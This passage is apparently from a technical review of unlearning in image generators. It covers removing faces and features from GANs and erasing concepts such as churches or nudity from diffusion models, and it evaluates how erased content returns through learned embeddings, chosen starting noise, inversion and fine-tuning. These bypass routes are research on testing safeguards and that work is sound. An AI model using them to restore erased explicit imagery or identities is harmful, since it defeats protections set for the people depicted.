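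Removing one feature from a GAN can change others too. Thirteen participants each removed glasses from their own copy of StyleGAN, then compared faces generated from the same latent codes before and after the removal. They saw no change except the glasses in 45% of cases, changes to one or two other features in 43%, and changes to more than two in 12%. These other changes were mainly due to age, since people with glasses in FFHQ tend to be older.

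The projection also sorts codes imperfectly. Given one PGGAN face with a fringe and one without, it scores the face with the fringe higher about 89% of the time, compared with 81% for beards. The retraining therefore misses some codes that should change and affects some harmless ones.

### The continuity problem

A generator's output changes smoothly with its latent code, which makes editing possible but makes removal harder. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* that a developer cannot simply delete the link between a code and its image, because the code must still produce a sensible image and nearby codes should not produce completely different ones.

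Suppose a code is one number and its "picture" is ten times that number. The person to remove is at code 5, with picture 50, and someone else is at code 5.5, with picture 55. The developer wants code 5 to give 0 and code 5.5 to still give 55. Between the two codes, the output used to rise by 5 and must now rise by 55, a slope eleven times as steep. Unless training holds the output at code 5.5 firmly in place, the change tends to spread and alter the second person's face as well.

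Moon and colleagues' rule avoids such a jump. A code exactly on the threshold does not move, so its picture stays the same, and the change grows gradually beyond the threshold. But every retrained face then has a borderline case as its target, such as the code (3, 1) in the example, whose projection is exactly 1.

Inversion rarely finds the exact code for a photograph, but Sun and colleagues noted that, because the latent space is continuous, retraining a nearby code should disrupt the true one too. To limit changes to the rest of the latent space, they choose a substitute image whose code is close to the original, such as the average face or a face partway towards it.

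### Removing one person

In *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) set out to remove a person from a generator, given a single photograph. A person is harder to remove than a pair of glasses because no single threshold separates one person from everyone else. Seo and colleagues plotted the codes of several photographs per person and found that each person's codes form a cluster, so removal has to cover a region around the photograph's code without changing other people whose codes are nearby.

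Their method, GUIDE, works on EG3D, a face generator built on StyleGAN2 that can show a head from different angles. An inversion network finds the person's code $w_u$. GUIDE then picks a substitute code

$$w_t = \bar w - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar w}{\lVert w_u - \bar w\rVert},$$

where $\bar w$ is the code of the average face and $d$ is a chosen distance. If the average is (0, 0), the person is at (3, 4) and $d$ is 5, the substitute is at (−3, −4), on the far side of the average face. Some later papers describe GUIDE as replacing people with the average face itself, but that would be the case $d = 0$. The retraining makes the person's code, and codes near it, produce the substitute, while random codes must keep their old pictures.

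To measure forgetting, researchers generate a face from the same code before and after the retraining and compare the two with a face recognition network. A similarity of 1 means the same face, and a value near 0 means the two look unrelated. In *LEGATO*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested GUIDE on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits that were not used to train EG3D. GUIDE worked better on the photograph used in the removal, where similarity fell to 0.02, than on other photographs of the same person, where it fell only to 0.23.

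In a trial on one celebrity, moving the substitute from the average face to GUIDE's usual distance past it lowered the similarity on the other photographs from 0.41 to 0.29. The stronger removal also disturbed the rest of the model more, raising the FID between random faces generated before and after removal from 5.75 to 7.15.

### Removing many people

A developer who accepts one removal request will probably get more. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that GUIDE handles multiple requests badly, because the faces it should keep drift towards one another. SUGAR gives each removed person a different substitute. A small network takes the person's offset from the average face and returns a new offset. Training keeps the substitute's internal features close to the original's so the face stays plausible, but pushes the finished face towards looking like someone else.

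SUGAR then retrains EG3D to generate the substitute faces. To limit damage to nearby faces in the latent space, it estimates which weights matter most for codes close to each removed person's and penalises changes to those weights. The table gives the similarity between faces generated before and after retraining, which should be high for kept faces and low for removed ones. The kept faces are from FFHQ.

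| People removed | Kept faces, GUIDE | Kept faces, SUGAR | Removed faces, GUIDE | Removed faces, SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

In the bottom row, GUIDE's low scores for removed faces mean little because GUIDE has destroyed the kept faces too. SUGAR does much better but still degrades the model. After 50 removals, a face it was supposed to keep scores 0.36, the same as the single removed face in the top row. This comparison is rough because Nguyen and colleagues do not break down the scores for removed faces by dataset. They report removing up to 200 people, but their main tables stop at 50.

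As expected from continuity, removing a person did the most damage to the generated faces of people whose codes lay close to that person's. Random faces far away hardly changed, even under GUIDE.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked 60 people to pick, from five generated faces, the one showing the same person as an original image. For removed people, 80–100% of participants failed with either method, which is no better than guessing. For kept people, participants chose correctly 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. These results are stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because nobody has established the score at which a face stops being recognisable.

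Giving each removed person a separate substitute also helps protect privacy. The faces removed by GUIDE formed a distinct group in the generator's internal features, so an outsider could learn that a particular person had asked for removal. Those removed by SUGAR were mixed in with the faces that were kept.

### Forgetting as a gradual change

LEGATO, Chen and colleagues' own method, leaves EG3D's weights alone and inserts small trainable adapters between its layers. Each adapter treats the features $h$ passing through it as a point that drifts with a learned velocity $v$:

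$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \Delta t\; v(h_k).$$

A feature that starts at 1.0 with a constant velocity of −0.5 reaches 0.2 after four steps of 0.4. The velocity is zero before training, so a new adapter changes nothing. A further penalty discourages sudden changes in velocity. The aim is to move the person's features smoothly to the substitute's without creating discontinuities in the surrounding space.

On CelebA-HQ, LEGATO lowered the similarity on other photographs of the removed person to 0.18, compared with 0.23 for GUIDE. It also changed the rest of the model less, with an FID of 6.09 between random faces generated before and after the removal, compared with 7.44. It trained 1.5 million parameters instead of 28 million. But an adapter made of ordinary layers, with no gradual drift, trained equally few parameters and reached a similarity of 0.16 and an FID of 7.08. The drifting adapter without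 the smoothness penalty reached 0.16 and 6.88. On these measures, LEGATO beats the ordinary adapter only at preserving the rest of the model, and most of that advantage comes from the penalty.

The step size has little effect on the strength of forgetting, although Chen and colleagues present it as a way to control it. A tenfold increase lowered the similarity on other photographs only from 0.18 to 0.15.

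LEGATO worked better than GUIDE when the team removed three people. On other photographs of those people, the similarity was 0.20 with LEGATO and 0.47 with GUIDE. Chen and colleagues prove that such removals need not interfere with one another, but the proof assumes that each person occupies a separate region and that training changes only the regions of the removed people. The damage to neighbours in the SUGAR experiments gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The scores in the SUGAR and LEGATO papers cannot be ranked together, because the papers report different results for a single removal by GUIDE. The SUGAR paper reports a similarity of 0.28, while the LEGATO paper reports between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the source of the photograph.

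### Working on the weights instead

*Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) retrains the generator instead of choosing substitutes in latent space. It first trains copies of the generator on unwanted examples until they produce only such images. It then retrains the original on acceptable examples, adding to the training loss a penalty that grows as the original's weights $\theta$ approach a copy's weights $\theta_N$. The penalty that usually worked best was $\exp(-\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_N\rVert^2)$. Changing the weights also rearranges the latent space.

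On a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, this method cut the number of faces with fringes by 90%, and the number with hats, bald heads and glasses by about 94% each. The FID from real photographs rose from 5.3 to between 9.5 and 11.2. On a generator of animal faces, the method removed 96% of cats but 79% of dogs.

A cruder approach is to move the weights in a straight line away from those of the copies. It removed baldness as well as the full method did, but its FID reached 23.4, against 11.1. Removing fringes this way also produced more male faces, because fringes are associated with female faces in the training photographs. The full method changed the balance of male and female faces much less.

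Tiwary and colleagues also trained a generator from scratch without the photographs labelled as showing glasses, and by their classifier's count this removed only 59% of the glasses. A generator trained without glasses should rarely draw them, so much of the remainder probably comes from classifier mistakes or mislabelled training photographs. A removal rate of 94% may therefore include faces that the classifier wrongly counted as wearing glasses.

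### Searching for what was removed

Nearly all these figures come from random codes or the codes of known photographs. A million random samples can fail to reveal a planted trigger, and they might also fail to reveal a face that the model can still produce after its removal. Moon and colleagues did search for remaining fringes in a PGGAN from which they had removed that feature. With white-box access, they adjusted each of 10,000 codes slightly to raise a classifier's score for fringes, then used a separately trained classifier to judge the results.

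The search raised the share of faces with fringes from 0.96% to 5.54% in the retrained model and from 3.54% to 14.28% in the original. Retraining made fringes harder to reach, but searching the retrained model still produced them more often than drawing random faces from the original. The search stayed close to each starting code, so a wider search might have found more fringes.

No one appears to have published a search of this kind for a removed person. The closest tests use other photographs of the person or, in Chen and colleagues' case, add random noise to the codes. LEGATO's similarity scores stayed low under noise, at 0.00 for the original photograph and 0.17 for the others. But random noise is unlikely to point towards one particular face, whereas a search would be directed at that face. A fair search would also need to compare the best match for the removed person with the best match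 for a stranger, because EG3D can approximate faces that were never in its training data.

LEGATO has two weaknesses. It leaves the original weights intact, so someone with a downloaded copy could recover the old generator by leaving out the adapters. Also, in the idealised form that the proofs assume, the adapters never send two internal states to the same one, so they move the person's features without destroying them. Some other internal state would still be moved to the features that produce the removed face, though it is not known whether any latent code produces that state.

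## How content is removed from diffusion models, and how it can still be reached

To remove a feature from a GAN, a developer first has to find the codes that produce it. Starting is easier with a text-to-image diffusion model because the unwanted concept usually has a name. Concept erasure uses that name to edit the weights so that, for example, a prompt with the word "church" no longer produces a church. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) distinguishes methods that fine-tune the weights through many small updates, such as ESD, from methods that calculate the new weights directly, such as UCE. Both examples date from 2023 and have been tested often.

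### ESD: training the model to avoid a word

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start with two copies of the model. The weights of one copy, $\theta^*$, stay frozen, and training changes the weights of the other, $\theta$. At each training step, the second copy begins to draw a church and stops partway, leaving a half-finished latent $x_t$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this latent twice, once with the word $c$ and once without it. The second copy then learns to make this prediction when it reads the word:

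$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \;\to\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the part of the prediction that comes from the word "church", and $\eta$ sets how far to move in the opposite direction. The target is the usual guidance formula with a negative strength, $s = -\eta$, and training builds this negative guidance into the weights.

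Suppose the original, frozen model predicts a noise value of 0.2 without the word and 0.5 with it. The word contributes 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the erased model's training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Ordinary guidance then multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the word. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's step uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, the erased model's step uses 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05.

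The aim is to divide each image's original probability by $P(c \mid x)^\eta$, where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability the original model assigns to the label "church" for image $x$. With $\eta = 1$, the probability of an image that fits the label with probability 0.8 falls by a factor of eight relative to that of an image that fits it with probability 0.1.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x hardly changed other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from pictures in those styles. The team therefore recommended ESD-x for a named artist and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and in 134 after ESD-u.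 It found them in 417 images from Stable Diffusion v2.0, which had been retrained on filtered data.

Churches were much harder to remove than the average object. An image classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's attempts and 54.2% after ESD-u, while the average across ten kinds of object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The edited model often left out the cross but kept the building. Erasure also made the model worse at generating other objects, whose recognition rate fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. A larger $\eta$ removes more but does more damage. In the nudity tests, raising it from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

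### UCE: redirecting a word in one calculation

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, takes less than a minute and involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit two matrices in the cross-attention layers. One matrix turns the text embedding $c$ into keys, which determine where in the picture each word applies. The other turns it into values, the information that the word adds there. To erase churches, the developer chooses a substitute such as "building" and looks for a new matrix $W$ that treats "church" as the old matrix treated "building":

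$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2 .$$

The set $E$ contains the embeddings to erase, each with a substitute $c_i^*$, and $P$ contains those to preserve. Every term is a squared distance, so a formula gives the best $W$ directly.

Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "church" at (1, 0), "bridge" at (0, 1) and "building" at (0, 0.5). The old matrix is the single row (4, 2), which gives "church" the value 4, "bridge" 2 and "building" 1. To lower "church" to 1 and keep "bridge" at 2, the developer changes the row to (1, 2). This also lowers a related word such as "chapel", at (0.8, 0.6), from 4.4 to 2.0, although the developer didn't list it. This spillover is useful when the word is a synonym but harmful when it is merely similar.

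*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that redirecting every erased concept to the same neutral target, such as an empty prompt, damages the model's ability to generate unrelated concepts more than choosing a target for each erased concept.

In the UCE team's own tests, the recognition rate for churches fell to 8.4% and the ten-object average to 2.6%, while other objects became slightly easier to recognise. The method could also erase 100 artists' styles at once with little loss of quality, but erasing 500 badly degraded the images. It was less effective on nudity, cutting detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

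### Both edits depend on the word

UCE changes only how the model processes text, and its calculation covers only the embeddings on the developer's lists. ESD's training covers more because it runs the whole network on half-finished pictures, but all of those pictures are generated from prompts containing the erased word. Its training target therefore doesn't specify what the model should do with a half-finished picture of a church when the prompt mentions only a stone building at dusk.

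ESD-u can affect such a prompt indirectly because it changes layers that every generation uses. The ESD team had good reason to edit those layers, since a network can draw an object that the prompt doesn't name. They compared two similar pictures of cars, one made with the word "car" in the prompt and one without. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was present, while self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, contributed in both cases.

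Both ESD and UCE have versions for newer generators. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss adapted to flow matching, with an added term that suppresses the model's attention to the text tokens that name the concept. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections of the text, like the matrices in the example. These versions still identify the concept by its wording.

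### Where steering can still enter

A user can influence an erased model's output at five points.

| Steering point | What it controls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | The meaning that the network receives from the prompt | White-box to set the numbers; black-box users can only change the words |
| Seed latent | The noise from which the image starts | White-box to choose it; a hosted service normally draws it at random |
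| Partly denoised latent | The layout and content already present when denoising begins | White-box, or a service that accepts a starting image |
| Internal activations | The features that the network computes during each step | White-box |
| Weights, through renewed fine-tuning | How the model responds to every later input | White-box, or a service that lets users fine-tune |

The text embedding is the closest to what the edits already cover. In the two-number example, the new row (1, 2) no longer gives "church" the value 4, but it does give that value to the embedding (0, 2). There may be no word with that embedding, so a test with ordinary prompts might never find it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) left the UCE-edited weights unchanged and learned a new embedding from pictures of an erased subject, which brought the subject back. Someone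 who can only type prompts has less freedom, but can still look for words whose embeddings have a similar effect.

The seed latent bypasses the edited text layers. It affects where shapes form and which of the many possible pictures for a prompt the model produces. Erasure training lowers the average chance of generating a church across the seed latents sampled during training, but may leave that chance almost unchanged for others.

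A partly denoised latent can already contain the erased object. Image-editing software creates such a latent by adding noise to an existing picture, then has the model remove the noise. If the picture shows a church, the latent still contains a faint version of it, which the model may restore even if the prompt doesn't mention a church. A later method, ACE, addresses this by applying the erasure to the model's predictions both with and without a prompt.

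The activations in a U-Net's middle layer, known as h-space, often have directions that match concepts, much as a GAN's latent space has a direction for smiles. Shifting the activations along one of these directions changes the picture after the network has processed the prompt. UCE doesn't edit the weights of the middle layer's self-attention or its other image-processing parts, so the features they compute could survive the edit. The comparison of the two cars makes this plausible, but it used an unedited model, so it doesn't show how well such steering works after erasure.

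Fine-tuning differs from the other four because it changes the edited weights. ESD and UCE don't lock those weights, so further training may reverse the edit, intentionally or not.

### Chance and the starting noise

An erased concept can return without deliberate steering when the random seed changes. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei et al., 2026) tested 200 prompts for explicit content on erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, first with a fixed seed and then with 20 others. For prompts that had appeared safe with the fixed seed, the concept returned under new seeds in 7% of images from the ESD model, 25% from the UCE model, and 55% from the worst method tested.

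These rates are per image, so repeated tries raise the risk. If every prompt that passed had a 7% failure rate, about 77% of them would fail at least once in 20 tries. The true share is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in certain prompts. Repeated tries need no special access, since a hosted service normally uses a new random seed latent for each request.

The team's explanation is that erasure training draws starting noise at random, and once a concept is partly suppressed, only some of that noise still produces it. Many updates therefore go to cases that were already safe. ESD trains for 1,000 steps with one example per step, which is very few for a latent of 16,384 numbers. More steps would cover more starting points but also do more damage to other content. SalUn, an erasure method that changes only the most influential weights, cut the rate to 1%, but of all the methods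 compared, its images matched harmless prompts least well and had the worst quality score.

In November 2026 the same group reported similar behaviour in models that turn noise into a picture in a single step. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same erased model, given the same prompt, could suppress the concept from some starting noise and show it from other noise. A one-step model has no later steps to correct the picture. The table compares failure rates from the two papers. The Receler method adds small trained modules to the network.

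| Model | Erasure method | One fixed seed per prompt | Twenty seeds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| SD-Turbo (one step) | ESD | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo (one step) | ESD | 34.5% | 23.7% |
| SDXL-Turbo (one step) | Receler | 39.5% | 15.9% |

For Stable Diffusion v1.4, testing with a fixed seed gives nearly the right overall rate but does not show which prompts are safe. For the one-step models, even the overall rate can be much too high or too low. The detector does not seem to be the main cause of the failures, since human annotators found the concept in 19.25% of images from the ESD version of SD-Turbo, using 100 prompts with 20 seeds each.

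The role of chance also depends on the concept. After erasure with ESD, a classifier recognised churches in 2.2% of SD-Turbo's attempts, down from 68%, and the average for ten objects was 0.24%. Erased objects appear so seldom that changing the seed rarely brings one back. Results varied far more between painting styles. The classifier never recognised Cubism after it was erased, but it still recognised Impressionism in 98% of images, slightly more often than before erasure.

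All these results come from ordinary random noise. Someone who controls the seed latent can also search for noise that brings the concept back, and such searches have succeeded on erased models. Komaei Koma and colleagues note that services that accept only prompts generally don't allow this control. They searched for such noise to find difficult starting points to train against.

### Fine-tuning brings concepts back

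Developers often fine-tune a published model on their own pictures to teach it a product range or a drawing style, for example. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could accidentally undo an earlier erasure. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other, randomly chosen subjects of the same general kind. In one task they erased cars, ships and birds. In another they erased the likenesses of 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased subjects in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

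| Erasure method | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

EraseDiff and SDD erase through training, as ESD does. UCE calculates its edit, and MACE combines the two approaches. The other two methods in the study, SalUn and SHS, had not erased the objects well to begin with.

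The fine-tuning pictures did not show the erased subjects, so they can't have taught the model to draw them, and most of that ability must have survived the erasure. In some cases, the erased subject appeared even when the prompt didn't ask for it. For example, after fine-tuning, a model from which the team had erased cars produced a car when the prompt asked for an airplane. Four methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one object task.

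UCE otherwise held up well. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is partly because it maps the concept directly to a more general one and edits only the cross-attention layers. In their tests, fine-tuning through small added modules brought back none of the removed content, and fine-tuning all the weights brought back only a little. But UCE had barely worked on violent, hateful and similar content in the first place, so its stability there doesn't show that the removal succeeded. A classifier flagged 64.9% of its images before fine-tuning and 67.0% after.

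The team also worked out why unrelated training can have this effect in a simplified model whose noise prediction is linear. Suppose erasure has set the weights to zero along one direction, (1, 0), and fine-tuning then moves them 10 units along (0.1, 0.995). Almost all of this movement has nothing to do with the erased direction, but the weight along that direction still rises from 0 to 1. The general result is a lower limit on the change:

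$$\lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)} .$$

The left side is the size of the weight change within the erased directions. On the right, $\gamma$ measures how much the fine-tuning directions overlap with the erased ones, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the erased directions. At $\alpha_t = 0.9$, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the denominator from 1 to 0.19, which makes the guaranteed change about five times as large. Pictures that hardly vary along the erased directions do little to constrain the model's weights there.

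The formula doesn't guarantee the accompanying text's conclusion that with any overlap, some of the erased content returns. It defines $\gamma$ by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with the erased directions, so the limit drops to zero if even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap with them. The proof also assumes a linear model, and real image generators are not linear. The experiments are better evidence, and they show large differences between methods, which the proof doesn't explain.

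*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content with every erasure method they examined.

Deliberate fine-tuning also overcomes UCE's resistance. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to restore ten erased objects using either the model's own noise predictions or pictures of the object. Using noise predictions raised the recognition rate for churches from 4.75% to 74.5% after ESD and from 25% to 76% after UCE, compared with 77% in the original model. Averaged over the ten objects, this method brought ESD models back to 76.7%, slightly above the original 74.9%, but UCE models only to 48.8%. Using pictures brought UCE models to 58.3% and ESD models to 47.0%. Restoring one object took less than seven minutes on a single graphics processor.

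Results also depend heavily on the implementation. ESD left churches recognisable in 54.2% of images in its creators' tests and 4.75% in Liu and Zhang's. For UCE, the two figures were 8.4% and 25%, which reverses the ranking. Showing that one method erases better than the other therefore requires testing both under the same settings, preferably by a team that invented neither.

### What "erased" should mean

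The disagreement over whether erasure works is partly about how to define it. Kim and Qi define the goal as output that doesn't show the erased concept when a prompt asks for it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* lists the usual requirements, which are that the model doesn't generate the concept, that erasure extends to synonyms, and that unrelated concepts stay intact. A tester can check all three with prompts, but a model that meets them could still generate the erased concept from an unusual embedding or after someone else fine-tunes it.

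The fine-tuning results show that someone with a model's weights can undo ESD. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", which introduced the method, had claimed that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and that a developer could therefore distribute the weights safely. ESD is still harder to disable than a separate image checker, which a user can switch off in seconds.

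Liu and Zhang argue for a stricter standard, under which a concept counts as erased only if no prompt can make the model produce it, even after small changes to the model's weights. In their view, current methods only suppress the concept for a limited set of prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes between methods that guide the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw it.

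The stricter standard may be impossible to meet if taken literally. In Liu and Zhang's formal version, erasure fails if a small change to the weights and a change of prompt give the concept any probability above zero. No finite number of generated images can rule out a very small probability, and the definition doesn't specify how small the change to the weights must be. With enough pictures of churches, a developer could train a model that had never seen a church to generate one. Recovery after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model retained the knowledge after erasure.

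Liu and Zhang's tables compare the erased models only with the original Stable Diffusion. A fairer test would compare the erased model with one trained without churches, to see whether the erased model relearns them faster or from fewer pictures. Liu and Zhang's recoveries without new pictures are more informative, as are the accidental recoveries that Suriyakumar and colleagues found, because in both cases the training included no examples of the missing concept.

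The definition of removal a developer needs depends mostly on who holds the weights. A hosted service that draws its own seed latents and accepts only text can reasonably aim for a model that doesn't produce the content when prompted, if it tests many wordings and many seeds for each. Once the weights are public, users have all five steering points, and the absence of the content on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of what a determined user can reach.

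A company might download a model, fine-tune it on its own harmless pictures and unknowingly restore content the developer had removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer should have made the removal permanent or whether responsibility passes to whoever did the fine-tuning, but leave the question open.

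## Testing whether an erased image can be reached from some starting noise

Anyone who holds an erased model's weights can choose the seed latent, so a thorough test has to cover starting noise as well as prompts. Nobody can try every seed latent, but a tester can use inversion to look for one that produces the erased image. If the model was meant to forget churches, for example, the tester runs a picture of a church backwards through it to find a seed latent, then generates an image from that seed with the same model. If the church reappears, the tester checks whether the seed looks like ordinary random noise. If it does, the model may still be able to generate churches without relying on the word "church".

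The seed check is needed because inversion can succeed even if the model has learned nothing about churches. The seed latent has as many numbers as the clean latent (16,384 in Stable Diffusion v1.4), so it can store the whole image of the church, and the model may only be reconstructing that image.

### Scoring the copy and the seed

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not on every combination. The concepts were churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a fish), Van Gogh's style and nudity. They guided each inversion with the picture's caption.

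They scored each copy by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error between the copy and the original. At 25 decibels the MSE is about 0.003, so a typical pixel is off by 5–6% of the full range. Every combination of method and concept averaged more than that, from 27.3 decibels for Van Gogh's brushwork to 34.3 for smoother pictures.

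To judge the seed $z$, they calculated its negative log-likelihood under the bell-curve distribution from which the software normally draws noise:

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i^2, \qquad D = 16{,}384.$$

Random seeds average about 23,250 on this score, with a standard deviation of about 90. The first term is the same for every seed, so the score varies only with the length of the vector $z$. A lower score means a more likely seed, but not necessarily a better one. A seed of all zeros has the lowest possible score, about 15,000, but the model produces a poor image from it because nearly all the noise it was trained on had a typical length.

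For this reason the team compared whole distributions of scores. They took the seeds of pictures that show the erased concept ($E$), the seeds of everyday photographs that don't ($R$), and random noise ($\mathcal N$), and defined the relative distance as

$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E,\mathcal N)}{\text{EMD}(R,\mathcal N)} .$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance the scores in one histogram must shift to turn it into another. Suppose random seeds score 100 on average, seeds for everyday photographs 96 and seeds for churches 90, and the three histograms have the same shape. The distance from random seeds is then 10 for churches and 4 for everyday photographs, so $d$ is 10/4, or 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that seeds for churches are as close to random noise as seeds for everyday photographs. Successful erasure should push $d$ far above 1.

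The highest value that Rusanovsky and colleagues report is 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, although their appendix gives 2.43. Even at that value, the seeds for parachutes overlapped with those for everyday photographs. The team used a value of 43 to illustrate a clean separation. The ratio compares how far two histograms lie from random noise, but not how wide they are. In the example, if individual scores commonly fall 5 points above or below their average, many seeds for churches will score the same as seeds for photographs.

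| Concept | Concept detected in copies, erased models | Concept detected in copies, original model | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96% | 96% | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 94–98% | 96% | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 80–86% | 82% | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 |
| Tench | 76–78% | 78% | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh's style | 88% | 88% | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
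| Nudity | 100% | 100% | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |

The original model scored 2.17 on parachutes, so ESD had hardly moved the seeds. The differences between concepts probably come more from the pictures than from erasure, since they also appeared in the original model. By this test, erasure made little difference to whether a picture could be copied.

The ratio can also hide a change that affects both groups. EraseDiff disturbed the inversion of every picture, harmless ones included. The seeds of everyday photographs lay about 14 times as far from random noise as in the original model, and the seeds of nudity pictures about five times as far. Because the ratio divides one distance by the other, EraseDiff scored only 0.54 on nudity, which on its own would suggest no forgetting.

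Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for multiple seeds that produce the same picture. They tested five pictures per concept and found at least ten seeds for each picture. In one case, the new seeds were about 152 units from the first, compared with about 181 between two independent random seeds, so they were not just small variations of the first seed. The copies were worse, at about 23 decibels for churches and Van Gogh, but the original model did no better. The team concluded that complete erasure may be intractable because a developer would have to deal with so many seeds.

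One of their own checks suggests a different reading. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and passed the shuffled image through a model with churches erased. The model roughly reproduced it, at 15 decibels, although it had surely never learned to draw such an image. The plausibility scores did differ, though. The shuffled image's seed scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the random average, while the intact church's seed scored 23,050, about two below it.

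### Prompts compared with inverted latents

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured both routes on the same models. The team used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday objects, such as airplanes, cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They generated 150 pictures of each object with unedited Stable Diffusion, inverted these pictures, and used the resulting seeds to generate new images with the erased models. An object detector then counted how often the object appeared.

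| How generation starts | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Seed from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Seed from the erased model, prompt naming the object | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Seed from unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Seed from unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4, prompt naming the object | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
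| Seed from unedited Stable Diffusion v1.5, empty prompt | 89.9% | 78.1% | 90.5% |

Without erasure, plain prompts produced the object 96.1% of the time. Erasure cut that rate to between 15.0% and 26.5%, but with white-box access and an empty prompt, inverted latents brought the rate back above 90% for all three models. That is close to the maximum, because the detector found the object in only 96.1% of the source pictures.

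According to the paper's summary, rates exceed 90% "when adversarial training is absent", meaning training against prompts designed to defeat the erasure. But Receler has such training and still reached 94.4% in the chosen-latent test. The qualification fits a different test, in which the team learned new text embeddings from pictures of the erased object. ESD and UCE both exceeded 90% in that test, while Receler stayed at 56.0%. Adversarial training helped against hostile text but gave no visible protection against a chosen latent, which is why the team's own remedy, IRECE, changes the latent during generation.

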